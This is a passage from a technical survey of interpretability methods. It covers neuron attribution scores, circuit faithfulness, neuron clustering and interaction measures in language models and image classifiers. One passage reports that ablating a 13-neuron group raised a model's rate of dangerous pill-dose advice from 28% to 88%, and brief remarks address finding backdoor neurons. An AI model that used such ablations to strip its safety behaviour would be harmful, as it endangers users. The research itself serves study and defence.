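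The exact calculation is infeasible for a real network because the number of subsets doubles with each added neuron. Ghorbani and Zou estimate the scores by removing neurons one by one in many random orders and averaging the drop in performance each neuron causes. They save time by treating further drops as 0 once the network has stopped working, and by concentrating on neurons that might still belong in the top 100. With these shortcuts, most filters in a small face classifier needed fewer than 10,000 samples, compared with about 100,000 for plain random sampling.

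They also scored all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, and removed filters by replacing their outputs with their averages. Removing the 10 highest-scoring filters reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. So the scores identify filters that the network depends on, although such filters are easier to find for general accuracy than for a narrow behaviour, because a filter that carries basic visual information matters for almost every image.

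Besides requiring a lot of computation, the method relies on networks with large parts missing, so a neuron could get credit for what it does in a network that nobody would ever run. Sundararajan and colleagues had a similar worry about Shapley values for inputs, where the calculation uses combinations very different from anything in training.

Searching directly for a good set of neurons accounts for interactions between neurons with less computation. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that choosing MLP neurons jointly found more influential sets than taking the neurons with the highest individual scores. The tests used GPT-2 Medium and DistilGPT-2, and the search took minutes, while the baseline methods took hours.

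### Faithfulness and completeness

To turn scores into a circuit, an analyst usually keeps the $k$ highest-scoring neurons. Faithfulness and completeness then check the whole set. Write $m(M)$ for the average value of $m$ in the full model $M$, $m(\varnothing)$ for its value when all the candidate neurons are ablated, $m(C)$ for its value when only those outside the circuit $C$ are ablated, and $m(M \setminus C)$ for its value when only the circuit is ablated. Then

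$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness}(C) = \frac{m(M\setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the model favours "are" by 5 logits when intact and by 1 logit when every neuron is ablated. If the circuit alone favours "are" by 4 logits, its faithfulness is $(4-1)/(5-1) = 0.75$. If the model still favours "are" by 2 logits when only the circuit is ablated, the circuit's completeness is $(2-1)/(5-1) = 0.25$.

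The second score, completeness, can reveal that a circuit is missing backup neurons. If a circuit contains only one of two interchangeable neurons, its faithfulness can still be 1, because that neuron is sufficient for the behaviour. But ablating the circuit leaves the other neuron working, so its completeness is also 1, which is normally the worst score. Faithfulness can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out neurons that oppose the behaviour.

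### About 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues used these scores to find out how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to match a verb to its subject. Their four sentence types range from simple ones, such as "The parents", to ones with a distracting noun, such as "The secretaries near the cars". For each type, they scored neurons on 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences, built circuits of different sizes, and tested them on 40 new pairs. They set ablated neurons to their average activation.

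Earlier work on language-model circuits had mostly used the MLP block's output, after the second weight matrix has added the neurons' output vectors together. Arora and colleagues first compared this with their own choice, the activations before that step. When both were scored with integrated gradients, circuits built from activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from outputs, at similar faithfulness and completeness.

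Each layer's block has 14,336 neurons but only 4,096 output coordinates, so the difference isn't due to having fewer neurons to choose from. Arora and colleagues explain it by arguing that activations form a privileged basis and outputs do not. When one neuron fires, it adds a vector to the output, which can change thousands of coordinates slightly. A circuit of output coordinates therefore needs many of them to capture what a single neuron did. The scores fit this explanation, since activations had more extreme scores than outputs, and a few high-scoring units can account for more of the behaviour.

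With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Replacing integrated gradients with RelP removed this difference. About 200 neurons were then enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, and scoring took one backward pass instead of ten. In Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, circuits were also much smaller when built from activations than from outputs.

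This matters because small circuits had been one of the main arguments for SAEs. In the small model Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 SAE features explained most of the same kind of behaviour, while 1,500 "neurons" explained only half. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier comparisons of this kind took their neurons from the MLP output. MLP output coordinates are not neurons in the terminology used here. The apparent advantage of SAEs therefore came partly from comparing them with the wrong units and partly from a noisy scoring method. Using neurons also avoids the need to train an SAE and the approximation error it introduces.

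The figure of 200 counts only MLP neurons. The attention blocks were not ablated, so they continued to move information between words. The figure also comes from a simple behaviour, since agreement offers only two answers and the sentences follow fixed templates. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the field needs better ways to cluster them. They also measured interactions, by scoring the connections between neurons and tracing a circuit for a question about the capital of Texas.

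### What the baseline does to the ranking

A score always compares a neuron's activation with some alternative, and different alternatives can rank different neurons highest. For example, imagine that three neurons all push the model towards "are" with a gradient of 0.5. The first is always active, the second is active in sentences of the tested form, and the third detects plurals.

| Neuron | Activation on plural / singular / average text | Score, paired baseline | Score, zero baseline | Score, mean baseline |
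|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always active | 5 / 5 / 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Sentence form | 3 / 3 / 0.2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Plural detector | 2 / 0 / 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

With a paired baseline, only the plural detector gets a nonzero score, because the other two neurons have the same activation in both sentences. With a zero baseline, the always-active neuron scores highest. With a mean baseline, the sentence-form neuron scores highest if the mean is taken over ordinary text, but it would score 0 if the mean were taken over the test sentences.

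All of these rankings are valid. A paired baseline suits a question about what distinguishes two inputs, while a zero baseline also finds neurons that the behaviour needs but that aren't specific to it, which can clutter the results. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) identifies a separate set of "always on" neurons, which are among the most important for more than 20% of prompts.

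Pairs are hard to obtain in practice. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the bottleneck that has largely confined circuit discovery to a few standard tasks. For a backdoor, the natural pair is the same input with and without the trigger, which a defender cannot construct without knowing the trigger.

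Arora and colleagues therefore repeated their test with single sentences and a zero baseline. Activations still gave much smaller circuits than outputs, and RelP still needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. This is encouraging, but the scores were based on the difference between the right and wrong verb, so they still had to specify which two answers to compare.

The same choice comes up when testing the finished circuit. In MIB, attribution patching had an error of 0.06 with paired inputs on the Mary-and-John task in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.25 with averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this because their test also ablated with paired inputs. Seth and colleagues warn that changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods, so scores from different papers are hard to compare.

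### Benchmark comparisons

No scoring method is best in every test. On the original MIB tasks, integrated gradients that vary the input did best on average. Arora and colleagues later added RelP to the comparison for Llama 3.1 8B, where its average error was 0.08, the same as plain attribution patching. RelP's large advantage in the GPT-2 Large test therefore doesn't carry over to every model and kind of component.

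MIB was also the basis of a competition in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components with unstable scores.

The strongest result since then is *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), which learns the scores by training. At each step, the method picks a random circuit size $k$ and gives every component a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to $k$. It uses these weights to blend each component's normal activation with its activation on the paired input, then adjusts the scores to preserve the behaviour. Repeating this for many sizes produces a single ranking. Because all the activations are blended at once, a score reflects what a component contributes when others are partly missing, which single-neuron patching cannot measure.

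The method scored 5.6 on MIB's official leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Arora, Acharya and colleagues explain why these figures are less impressive than they look. The score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so very high values at some sizes can offset poor ones at others, and large circuits contribute most of the area. A random ranking scores about 0.25 just because its faithfulness rises to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it.

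They therefore added a second measure, which emphasises small circuits and counts how often the model still prefers the right answer. They also extended the tests to single MLP neurons in Llama. Their method had the highest leaderboard-style score for every type of component, but integrated gradients, an older method, sometimes scored slightly higher on the second measure. That measure is more relevant to finding a small group of neurons, so integrated gradients remains competitive for that purpose.

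Another way to test scores is to check whether the highest-scoring neurons include ones that researchers have already identified. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* does this for arithmetic. The 40 neurons with the highest gradient-based scores included 60.7% to 93.3% of those from an earlier study, depending on the case.

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, tested scores by removing parts of the model on a larger scale. They removed rows of weight matrices, including those in attention blocks, so only some of the rows correspond to neurons. They removed either the lowest-scoring or the highest-scoring 30% of rows and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. If the scoring method is good, perplexity should rise little when the lowest-scoring rows are removed and a lot when the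 highest-scoring rows are. They also checked how closely a ranking from 8 text samples matched one from 128. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Scoring method | Rank correlation, 8 vs 128 samples | Perplexity without lowest 30% | Perplexity without highest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Weight size times activation (Wanda) | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
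| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1.4 million |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8.3 million |
| Integrated gradients and LRP combined | 0.945 | 66 | 1.5 million |

Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a perplexity of 139,874 is worse than guessing at random. Average activation gave almost the same ranking each time, but it ranked as dispensable some rows that the model could not work without. A stable ranking is therefore poor evidence that the scores are right. How strongly a neuron fires is also a poor guide to how much it matters, at least for predicting text in general.

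Eswar and colleagues then scored rows for a specific behaviour by contrasting harmful and harmless requests. Zeroing the rows chosen by either integrated gradients or LRP made models refuse requests about hate and crime, even though the two sets of rows had little overlap. Several different sets can produce the same behaviour, so the neurons that one method ranks highest may be only one of several sets that an analyst could have sorted into groups.

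## Sorting neurons into groups

Sorting neurons into groups requires a measure of how similar two neurons are and an algorithm that groups them by that similarity. The measure determines what the neurons in a group have in common. Researchers have grouped neurons by how strongly they connect, whether they fire together, whether they respond to the same concept, and whether they play the same role in a circuit.

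### Connection weights

Grouping neurons by connection weights requires only the trained network, not data. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treat the network as a graph with neurons as nodes. An edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers, and its strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. They look for groups of neurons that are strongly connected to each other and weakly connected to the rest.

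Simply cutting the graph where the least total strength crosses the boundary works badly. As *GANC* (2011) explains, the cheapest cut often splits off many very small groups. The normalised cut avoids this by dividing what leaves each group by the group's total strength:

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the edges leaving group $X_i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of the edge strengths of each neuron in the group. Each term is therefore the share of a group's edge strength that goes to neurons outside it, and lower values are better.

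Finding the best grouping exactly is infeasible for a large graph, so Filan and colleagues approximate it with spectral clustering:

1. Put the edge strengths in a matrix $A$ and each neuron's total strength in a diagonal matrix $D$. Compute the normalised Laplacian, $D^{-1}(D-A)$.
2. Find the $k$ eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector has one entry per neuron.
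3. Use a neuron's $k$ entries as its coordinates, and sort the neurons with k-means. This algorithm places $k$ centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.

If the graph consisted of $k$ unconnected pieces, all neurons in a piece would get the same coordinates. Weak links between the pieces change these coordinates only slightly, so k-means can still separate the pieces.

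Agglomerative clustering starts with every neuron in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups. Ward's method merges the pair that adds least to the spread within groups, while *GANC* merges groups to keep the normalised cut low. The mergers form a tree, which an analyst can cut to get any number of groups.

Filan and colleagues split networks into 12 groups and compared each network's n-cut with that of copies whose weights they shuffled within each layer. A shuffled copy has the same weights in different places, so any advantage of the trained network comes from how training arranged the weights. Six large image classifiers each did better than 99 of their 100 shuffled copies. Smaller networks gave mixed results. A mid-sized classifier usually did no better than its copies unless its training combined pruning (removing weak weights) with dropout (randomly switching off neurons).

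They suspected that such groups form when parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they trained small networks on pictures of two handwritten digits side by side. In one version, the digits differed and the answer was the last digit of their sum, so a network could usefully process each half separately. In the other, both digits were the same and the answer was that digit. Networks trained on sums had an n-cut further below that of their shuffled copies than the other networks did, but their n-cut itself was no lower, so the support for the idea is fairly weak.

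A low n-cut also doesn't show that a group does anything recognisable. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. A group counted as important if removing it reduced accuracy a lot, and as coherent if a single generated image could strongly excite its neurons. An unusually large number of groups were important, but the typical group often was not. In one mid-sized classifier, groups based on weights were on average less important than random ones.

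The groups were more reliably coherent, though not in a way that matched the classes the network was trained to recognise. Hod and colleagues repeated the tests with groups based on correlated activations and, to their surprise, found no clear overall difference. The coherence test probably favours correlated groups, since one image can more easily excite neurons whose activations rise and fall together. Weight-based groups lack this advantage but still did better than random groups in most networks.

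This approach doesn't transfer directly to language models, whose neurons affect each other through the residual stream. More recent work on these models mostly groups neurons by what they do on actual inputs.

### Firing together

In *Deep Neural Model Inspection and Comparison via Functional Neuron Pathways*, Fiacco, Choudhary and Rose (2019) argued that we cannot tell from the weights alone which neurons work together, because neurons fire together only when the network is in use. They recorded activations in a table with one row per input and one column per neuron, then applied principal component analysis to find combinations of neurons whose activations vary together. In each combination, or "pathway", every neuron has a loading that measures how strongly it takes part.

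They kept enough pathways to account for about 75% of the variation, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. This meant keeping 15 pathways in one model and 175 in another, both of which judge whether one sentence follows from another.

To find out what the pathways did, Fiacco and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a known property from the activations. If a pathway handled negation, its loadings should resemble the weights of the negation probe. In the 15-pathway model, the negation probe worked perfectly, but its weights had a rank correlation of only 0.08 with the loadings of the best-matching pathway. Across all properties and models, the highest correlation was 0.29. The models clearly encoded these properties, but the main patterns of joint firing corresponded to something else.

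Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, had a more practical aim. They turned models from T5, an older family of language models, into mixture-of-experts models by cutting their MLP blocks into small experts. For two neurons with ReLU activations $h_n$ and $h_m$, their measure was

$$\text{co-activation}(n,m)=\sum_x h_n(x)\,h_m(x)$$

An input $x$ adds to the sum only if both neurons fire. A graph-partitioning algorithm then divided each layer into groups of 32 neurons, keeping strongly co-active neurons together, and a small router chose which groups to use for each input. The models kept over 95% of their performance while using 10–30% of their MLP parameters. Grouping neurons by co-activation also worked better than grouping them by the similarity of their input weights.

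The result shows that neurons fire together consistently enough to be useful, but not that a model's functions come in blocks of 32. Zhang and colleagues made the groups equal in size so that computers could process them efficiently. The measure can also mislead about function, because a neuron that fires strongly on every input is co-active with every other neuron. It assumes that activations are never negative, so in today's gated models an analyst would probably need to treat a neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

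*Checking Functional Modularity in DNN By Biclustering Task-specific Hidden Neurons* (2019) replaces the activations in the table with importance scores. Biclustering then groups neurons and inputs at the same time, so each group of neurons is paired with the inputs for which it matters. Clustering only the inputs is a different technique, which defenders use to look for poisoned training data.

### Four neurons, two groupings

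Grouping neurons by connection weights and grouping them by co-activation can give opposite results. For example, an image classifier might have a wheel neuron and a windscreen neuron in one layer, and a round-fruit neuron and a glass-bowl neuron in the next. Wheels are round but aren't fruit, so the wheel neuron strongly inhibits the round-fruit neuron, with a weight of −6. The windscreen neuron inhibits the glass-bowl neuron with the same weight. The other two connections have weights of −1. The table gives the neurons' activations on four pictures.

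| Picture | Wheel | Windscreen | Round fruit | Glass bowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Car 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fruit bowl 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Fruit bowl 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The co-activation of wheel and windscreen is 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12, and that of fruit and bowl is 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 8. Every other pair scores 0, so the groups are {wheel, windscreen} and {fruit, bowl}.

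The weight graph ignores signs, so it has two edges of strength 6 and two of strength 1. Each neuron's edge strengths add up to 7, so each pair of neurons has a total of 14. Grouping wheel with fruit and windscreen with bowl cuts edges with a total strength of 2, which gives an n-cut of 2/14 + 2/14 ≈ 0.29. The co-activation groups would have an n-cut of 14/14 + 14/14 = 2, the worst possible for two groups. Spectral clustering finds the split with the lower n-cut because the second eigenvector is +1 for wheel and fruit and −1 for windscreen and bowl.

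Both answers are reasonable. Co-activation shows which neurons respond to the same scenes, while the weights show which neurons act on each other, even if one only keeps the other silent. But it would be a mistake to call {wheel, fruit} a group for "round things", because the two neurons never fire together.

Correlation may not agree with co-activation either. Hod and colleagues squared their correlations, so a perfect negative correlation counts as much as a perfect positive one. For the activations in the table, the wheel neuron's squared rank correlation is 0.79 with the fruit neuron and only 0.60 with the windscreen neuron.

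### Shared concept

Another approach starts from a concept and looks for the neurons that represent it. In *HINT*, Wang, Lee and Qi (2022) took concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words from specific to general, such as husky, dog and animal. For each concept, they used gradients to find the positions in a layer's feature maps that mattered for it, then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the activations there from those for other concepts and for the background.

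A neuron's score for a concept is its estimated Shapley value in this classifier. The ten highest-scoring neurons form the concept's group. A neuron can belong to many groups because there is no clustering step. In one layer of VGG-19, neuron 445 contributed most to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", although the network was trained only on labels for specific categories.

Some overlaps were less sensible. The groups for "bird" and "car" shared neurons, and the bird classifier responded to car wheels. Wang and colleagues could see the shared neurons because their method allows overlapping groups. A method that put each neuron in only one group would have assigned them to either birds or cars and hidden the ambiguity.

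When methods start from a list of concepts, a neuron for something outside the list never gets a suitable group. More recent methods for image classifiers derive the concepts from the network's responses. Cao and colleagues, for instance, group neurons if the images that activate them most strongly show similar visual features. Kwon (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, also requires the neurons to depend on one another, combining shared meaning with connectivity.

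### Shared role in a circuit

The text around where a language model's neuron fires may not reveal the neuron's role. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's firing only in the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their method, ADAG, therefore groups neurons by what makes them fire and how they affect the output, even when the cause or effect is far away in the text.

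The method first uses RelP to find the important neurons for each prompt. It then describes each neuron $f$ with two lists of numbers:

$$\text{input}_i(f)=x_i\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},\qquad \text{output}_j(f)=f\cdot\frac{\partial\,\text{logit}_j}{\partial f}$$

The input list contains the contribution of each token $x_i$ to the neuron's activation. The output list contains the neuron's contribution to each of the model's five highest logits.

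To compare two neurons, ADAG computes the cosine similarity of their input lists and of their output lists, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. It sets negative values to zero, giving $a$ and $b$, and combines them with the harmonic mean:

$$s=\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

The harmonic mean is high only when both similarities are high. With $a=0.9$ and $b=0.1$, it is 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.5. If two neurons both respond to "Dallas" but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, their similarity is zero. ADAG averages $s$ over the prompts in which both neurons are important and passes the results to spectral clustering.

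A language model then writes descriptions of what drives each group and what the group promotes. A second model uses each description to predict the original scores, and ADAG keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with them. Arora and colleagues tested this on eight groups that researchers had assembled by hand. For inputs, the automatic descriptions did about as well as an expert's (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78). For outputs, they did better (0.81 against 0.65), though the expert had one attempt at each description and the model had twenty.

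The whole method was run on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", with the number of groups set to 64. The model normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Ablating a group labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas", and ablating "Dallas Texas" reduced the probability of "Austin" to 52.7%. Ablating most other groups had little effect, and many were about irrelevant places, such as Cedar Rapids in Iowa.

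A second test used a prompt that sometimes gets the model to recommend a dangerous dose of pills, and it produced harmful advice in 28% of attempts. Ablating a group of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this rate to 88%, as the label would suggest, although 21% of the answers became incoherent. But ablating the group labelled "medication safety deflection" lowered the rate to 0%, when removing a safety mechanism should have raised it. A label can therefore describe a group's scores well and still mislead about what the group does.

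A few months later, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tried a simpler method in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They described each unit in a circuit from texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes, then asked a language model to group the descriptions. Most of their tests used transcoder features, which come from a learned dictionary similar to an SAE's. Given a group's description, a judge model picked out the member among ten candidates 93% of the time for the automatic groups, 67% for groups made by people and 22% for random groups. This test favours their method, which builds groups from the same descriptions that the judge reads. When the judge had to recognise example texts instead, the automatic and human groups scored about the same.

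The method placed only 22% of the MLP neurons in its circuits into groups, compared with 60% of transcoder features. Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons don't represent a clear concept, which would be hard to reconcile with Cammarata's 90% estimate. However, they kept about three times as many neurons as features per circuit. They also told the model not to form groups for grammar or sentence structure, so a neuron with a clear grammatical function would count as ungrouped.

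Their arithmetic test exposed a more serious problem, which is that groups can be coherent without explaining how the model gets its answer. Earlier research had found that language models add numbers through two parallel pathways, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the answer. But of the 1,885 groups the method produced on addition problems, only 12 had names that referred to any arithmetic mechanism. Most had names like "plus sign" or "digit tokens". The judge could still pick out group members 87% of the time in a sample of these circuits. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* relies less on fixed descriptions and groups features by how they respond to prompts that vary one concept at a time.

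### Choosing the number of groups

A standard guide to the number of groups is the silhouette score. For neuron $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other members of its group, and let $b_i$ be its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Then

$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}$$

The score is close to 1 if the neuron fits its group well, around 0 if it lies between two groups, and negative if another group would suit it better. An analyst can cluster the neurons several times with different numbers of groups and choose the number with the highest average score.

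The silhouette depends on the distance measure. Suppose distance in the four-neuron example is 1 minus the cosine similarity of activations. In the co-activation groups, the wheel neuron is 0.08 from its partner and 1 from the other group, so it scores 0.92. In the weight-based groups, it is 1 from its partner and on average 0.54 from the other group, so it scores −0.46. The low score confirms only that the weight-based groups don't reflect joint firing, which doesn't make the grouping wrong.

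Arora and colleagues used the silhouette to compare algorithms but chose the number of groups by hand. They also measured how uneven the groups were and how often a group contained two neurons with entirely opposite effects on the output. These are some of their results for 64 groups on the capitals questions:

| Method | Silhouette | Unevenness of group sizes | Pairs with opposite effects |
|---|---|---|---|
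| ADAG (normalised spectral, harmonic mean) | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.0% |
| Unnormalised spectral, ordinary mean | 0.27 | 2.04 | 5.2% |
| k-means | 0.02 | 4.16 | 10.3% |
| Ward | −0.05 | 5.18 | 12.4% |

The method with the highest silhouette score produced much more uneven groups, so choosing by silhouette alone would have been a mistake. Even ADAG's score of 0.19 is low. With 16 groups, its score was 0.07, which suggests that these neurons don't fall into a few well-separated groups.

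Hod and colleagues also fixed the number of groups in advance, using 16 for small networks and 32 for large ones. They found similar results when they repeated some of the small-network tests with 8 and 12 groups. This supports their general conclusions, but the membership of each group still changes with the number of groups.

### Overlap and stability

Spectral clustering, k-means and Ward's method all put each neuron in exactly one group. This works poorly for a neuron with more than one role, such as one that helps Llama name both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel author. HINT's rankings and the pathways of Fiacco and colleagues allow overlap, but the analyst must decide where each group ends. One could also split a neuron before grouping it, for example into the "modes" that Tigges and colleagues found by clustering the contexts in which a single neuron acts.

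Repeating the procedure can also change the groups, because k-means starts from random centres. Programs usually run it several times and keep the best result. Filan and colleagues found clustering less stable in large image classifiers and raised the number of starts from 10 to 100. Some of their smaller networks had an n-cut near zero because a few neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. They retrained these networks until this no longer happened.

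When a network is retrained with a different random seed, neuron 12 in the new network has no particular relation to neuron 12 in the old one. Hod and colleagues trained five copies of each small network, but they could only use the copies to test whether groups tend to be important or coherent in general.

A simple check within one network is to group the neurons twice and count the pairs that are together in both groupings or apart in both. The two groupings in the four-neuron example agree on only two of the six pairs. Grouping the neurons separately on each half of a dataset would show how much the groups depend on the chosen inputs. ADAG may be sensitive to this choice, since two neurons that are both important in only one prompt get their similarity from that prompt alone.

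Weight-based groups don't depend on a dataset, which could matter for backdoors. A neuron that fires only on a trigger has zero co-activation with every other neuron in clean data, so co-activation gives no reason to group it with any of them. Its weights can still be examined, although they don't reveal what the trigger is.

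## Measuring interactions between neurons and between groups

Researchers use "interaction" to mean influence, where an earlier neuron changes the activation of a later one. They also use it to mean a joint effect, where ablating two neurons together changes the output by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. The edges in a circuit diagram usually show influence and can easily miss joint effects, which may occur between two neurons in the same layer that have no connection.

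### Edge weights and attribution flow

To measure how much a source neuron $s$ influences a later target neuron $t$, Arora and colleagues reuse activation times gradient, with the target's activation in place of the model's output:

$$e_{s\to t} = v_s(x)\,\frac{\partial v_t}{\partial v_s}$$

They compute the gradient with RelP or, for comparison, with integrated gradients. The result estimates how much of the target's activation came from the source.

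A large edge into a neuron that barely affects the answer is of little interest. They therefore take the share of the target's activation that came from the source and multiply it by the target's own importance score $c(v_t)$. They call the result attribution flow:

$$\text{flow}_{s\to t} = \frac{e_{s\to t}}{v_t(x)}\;c(v_t)$$

For example, suppose the source has an activation of 2 and the gradient is 1.5, so the source accounts for 2 × 1.5 = 3 of the target's activation of 4. If the target contributes 0.8 to the output, the flow is 3/4 × 0.8 = 0.6. Dividing by the target's activation also makes the measure work for gated neurons that act through negative activations. If the source accounted for −3 of an activation of −4, and the target still contributed 0.8, the flow would again be 0.6.

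An edge can represent a direct effect or a total effect. Suppose the source adds 1 to the target directly, and also excites a neuron in a layer between them, which adds another 2. The direct effect is 1 and the total effect is 3. Arora and colleagues isolate the direct effect by blocking the gradient through the MLP blocks of the layers in between. A diagram of total effects counts some influence twice, once on the edge from source to target and again on the edges into and out of the middle neuron.

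Even a direct effect can travel through attention blocks. But RelP freezes the attention weights, so the edge leaves out any influence a neuron has by changing which tokens later layers attend to.

They tested the edges on subject–verb agreement. For each example, they took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which form up to 500,000 pairs, and kept only the edges with the largest flows. They removed any neuron that lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges. Direct effects computed with RelP worked best, reaching over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. Total effects and integrated gradients did worse. That is still a lot of edges for one rule of grammar, since the 200 or so neurons that were enough in the earlier test form fewer than 20,000 pairs.

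Edges can also be computed from the weights. Comparing one unit's output vector with a later unit's input pattern gives a fixed connection strength, but two strongly connected units may never fire together, like the wheel and round-fruit neurons from the earlier example. Anthropic researchers writing in Transformer Circuits Thread therefore adjust these strengths using statistics on how features from a learned dictionary fire together. In one case, this separated two features that both seemed to represent "green" but affected completely different later features.

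### The Texas circuit

Arora and colleagues used their method to trace how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The task comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that used learned features instead of neurons. A model that reasons in steps should get from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin.

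They kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits, except for 12 they excluded by hand. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They then picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions were particularly meaningful and sorted these by hand into six groups that match the categories in the earlier study.

| Group | Neurons | Layers (0–31) | Some of the descriptions | Did steering change the top answer? |
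|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3–20 | "capital" in English and other languages; Washington, D.C. | Yes |
| State | 6 | 0–21 | "state" in English and other languages; statehood | No |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Texas | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17–23 | all mention capitals | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30–31 | one responds to words ending in "un" | Yes |

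To steer a group, they multiplied its neurons' activations by a number between −4 and 4, which they chose separately for each group. The model's new answers fitted the groups' labels. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state.

Arora and colleagues varied the activation of the highest-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" group, which is in layer 23, between zero and twice its normal value on all 50 questions in their dataset. For most questions, changing this one neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

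Arora and colleagues ablated ADAG's "Dallas Texas" group instead of steering it with a chosen multiplier. The effect was similar to that of the hand-picked "Texas" group. The probability that "Austin" lost went mostly to "Oklahoma" (22.1%) and "Atlanta" (11.8%). "Oklahoma" is probably the start of "Oklahoma City", so both look like capitals of other states.

The groups can also help explain mistakes. On a question whose answer is Atlanta, the model tended to output "Georgia", and ablating almost any group left "Georgia" as the top answer. Only ablating a group labelled "state name bias" put "Atlanta" ahead, by 43.6% to 34.0%.

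These results are good evidence that the model goes through an intermediate step about Texas, but weaker evidence for the six-group diagram as a whole. Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons for their meaningful descriptions, so the diagram leaves out the other 234. Choosing a multiplier for each group also made it easier to find one that changed the answer. Steering a group shows how it affects the answer, but not whether the "Dallas" neurons act through the "Texas" neurons. One could test that by suppressing the "Dallas" neurons and checking whether the activations of the "Texas" neurons fall. NeurFlow, the method for image classifiers, assigns weights to such connections between whole groups.

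The "state" group is harder to interpret. Perhaps it does not matter for this question, or perhaps other neurons can compensate when it is suppressed. Steering one group at a time can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Joint effects of two neurons

Let $\Delta(S)$ be the drop in the output when an analyst ablates the neurons in set $S$. The joint effect of neurons $i$ and $j$ is

$$I(i,j)=\Delta(\{i,j\})-\Delta(\{i\})-\Delta(\{j\})$$

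The table works this out for three simple outputs. Both neurons start with an activation of 1, and ablation sets an activation to 0.

| Output | $\Delta(\{a\})$ | $\Delta(\{b\})$ | $\Delta(\{a,b\})$ | $I(a,b)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| $\max(a,b)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| $\min(a,b)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

$I(i,j)$ is also the amount by which the effect of ablating $i$ grows when $j$ has already been ablated. With the maximum, either neuron is enough, so ablating $a$ has no effect unless $b$ is also ablated, and a positive value therefore suggests redundancy. With the minimum, the output depends on both neurons, so ablating the second has no further effect, and a negative value suggests dependence.

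GPT-2 Small shows a well-studied form of redundancy when it predicts the final name in sentences like "John gave an apple to Mary." The redundancy is among attention heads, the units that make up an attention block. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that ablating the three main heads that supply the right name lowered the model's preference for it by only 0.28, from 2.57. Ablating eight backup heads as well brought the total drop to 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 obtained by adding the eleven heads' separate effects. For a random set of eleven heads, the combined effect was roughly the sum of the separate effects.

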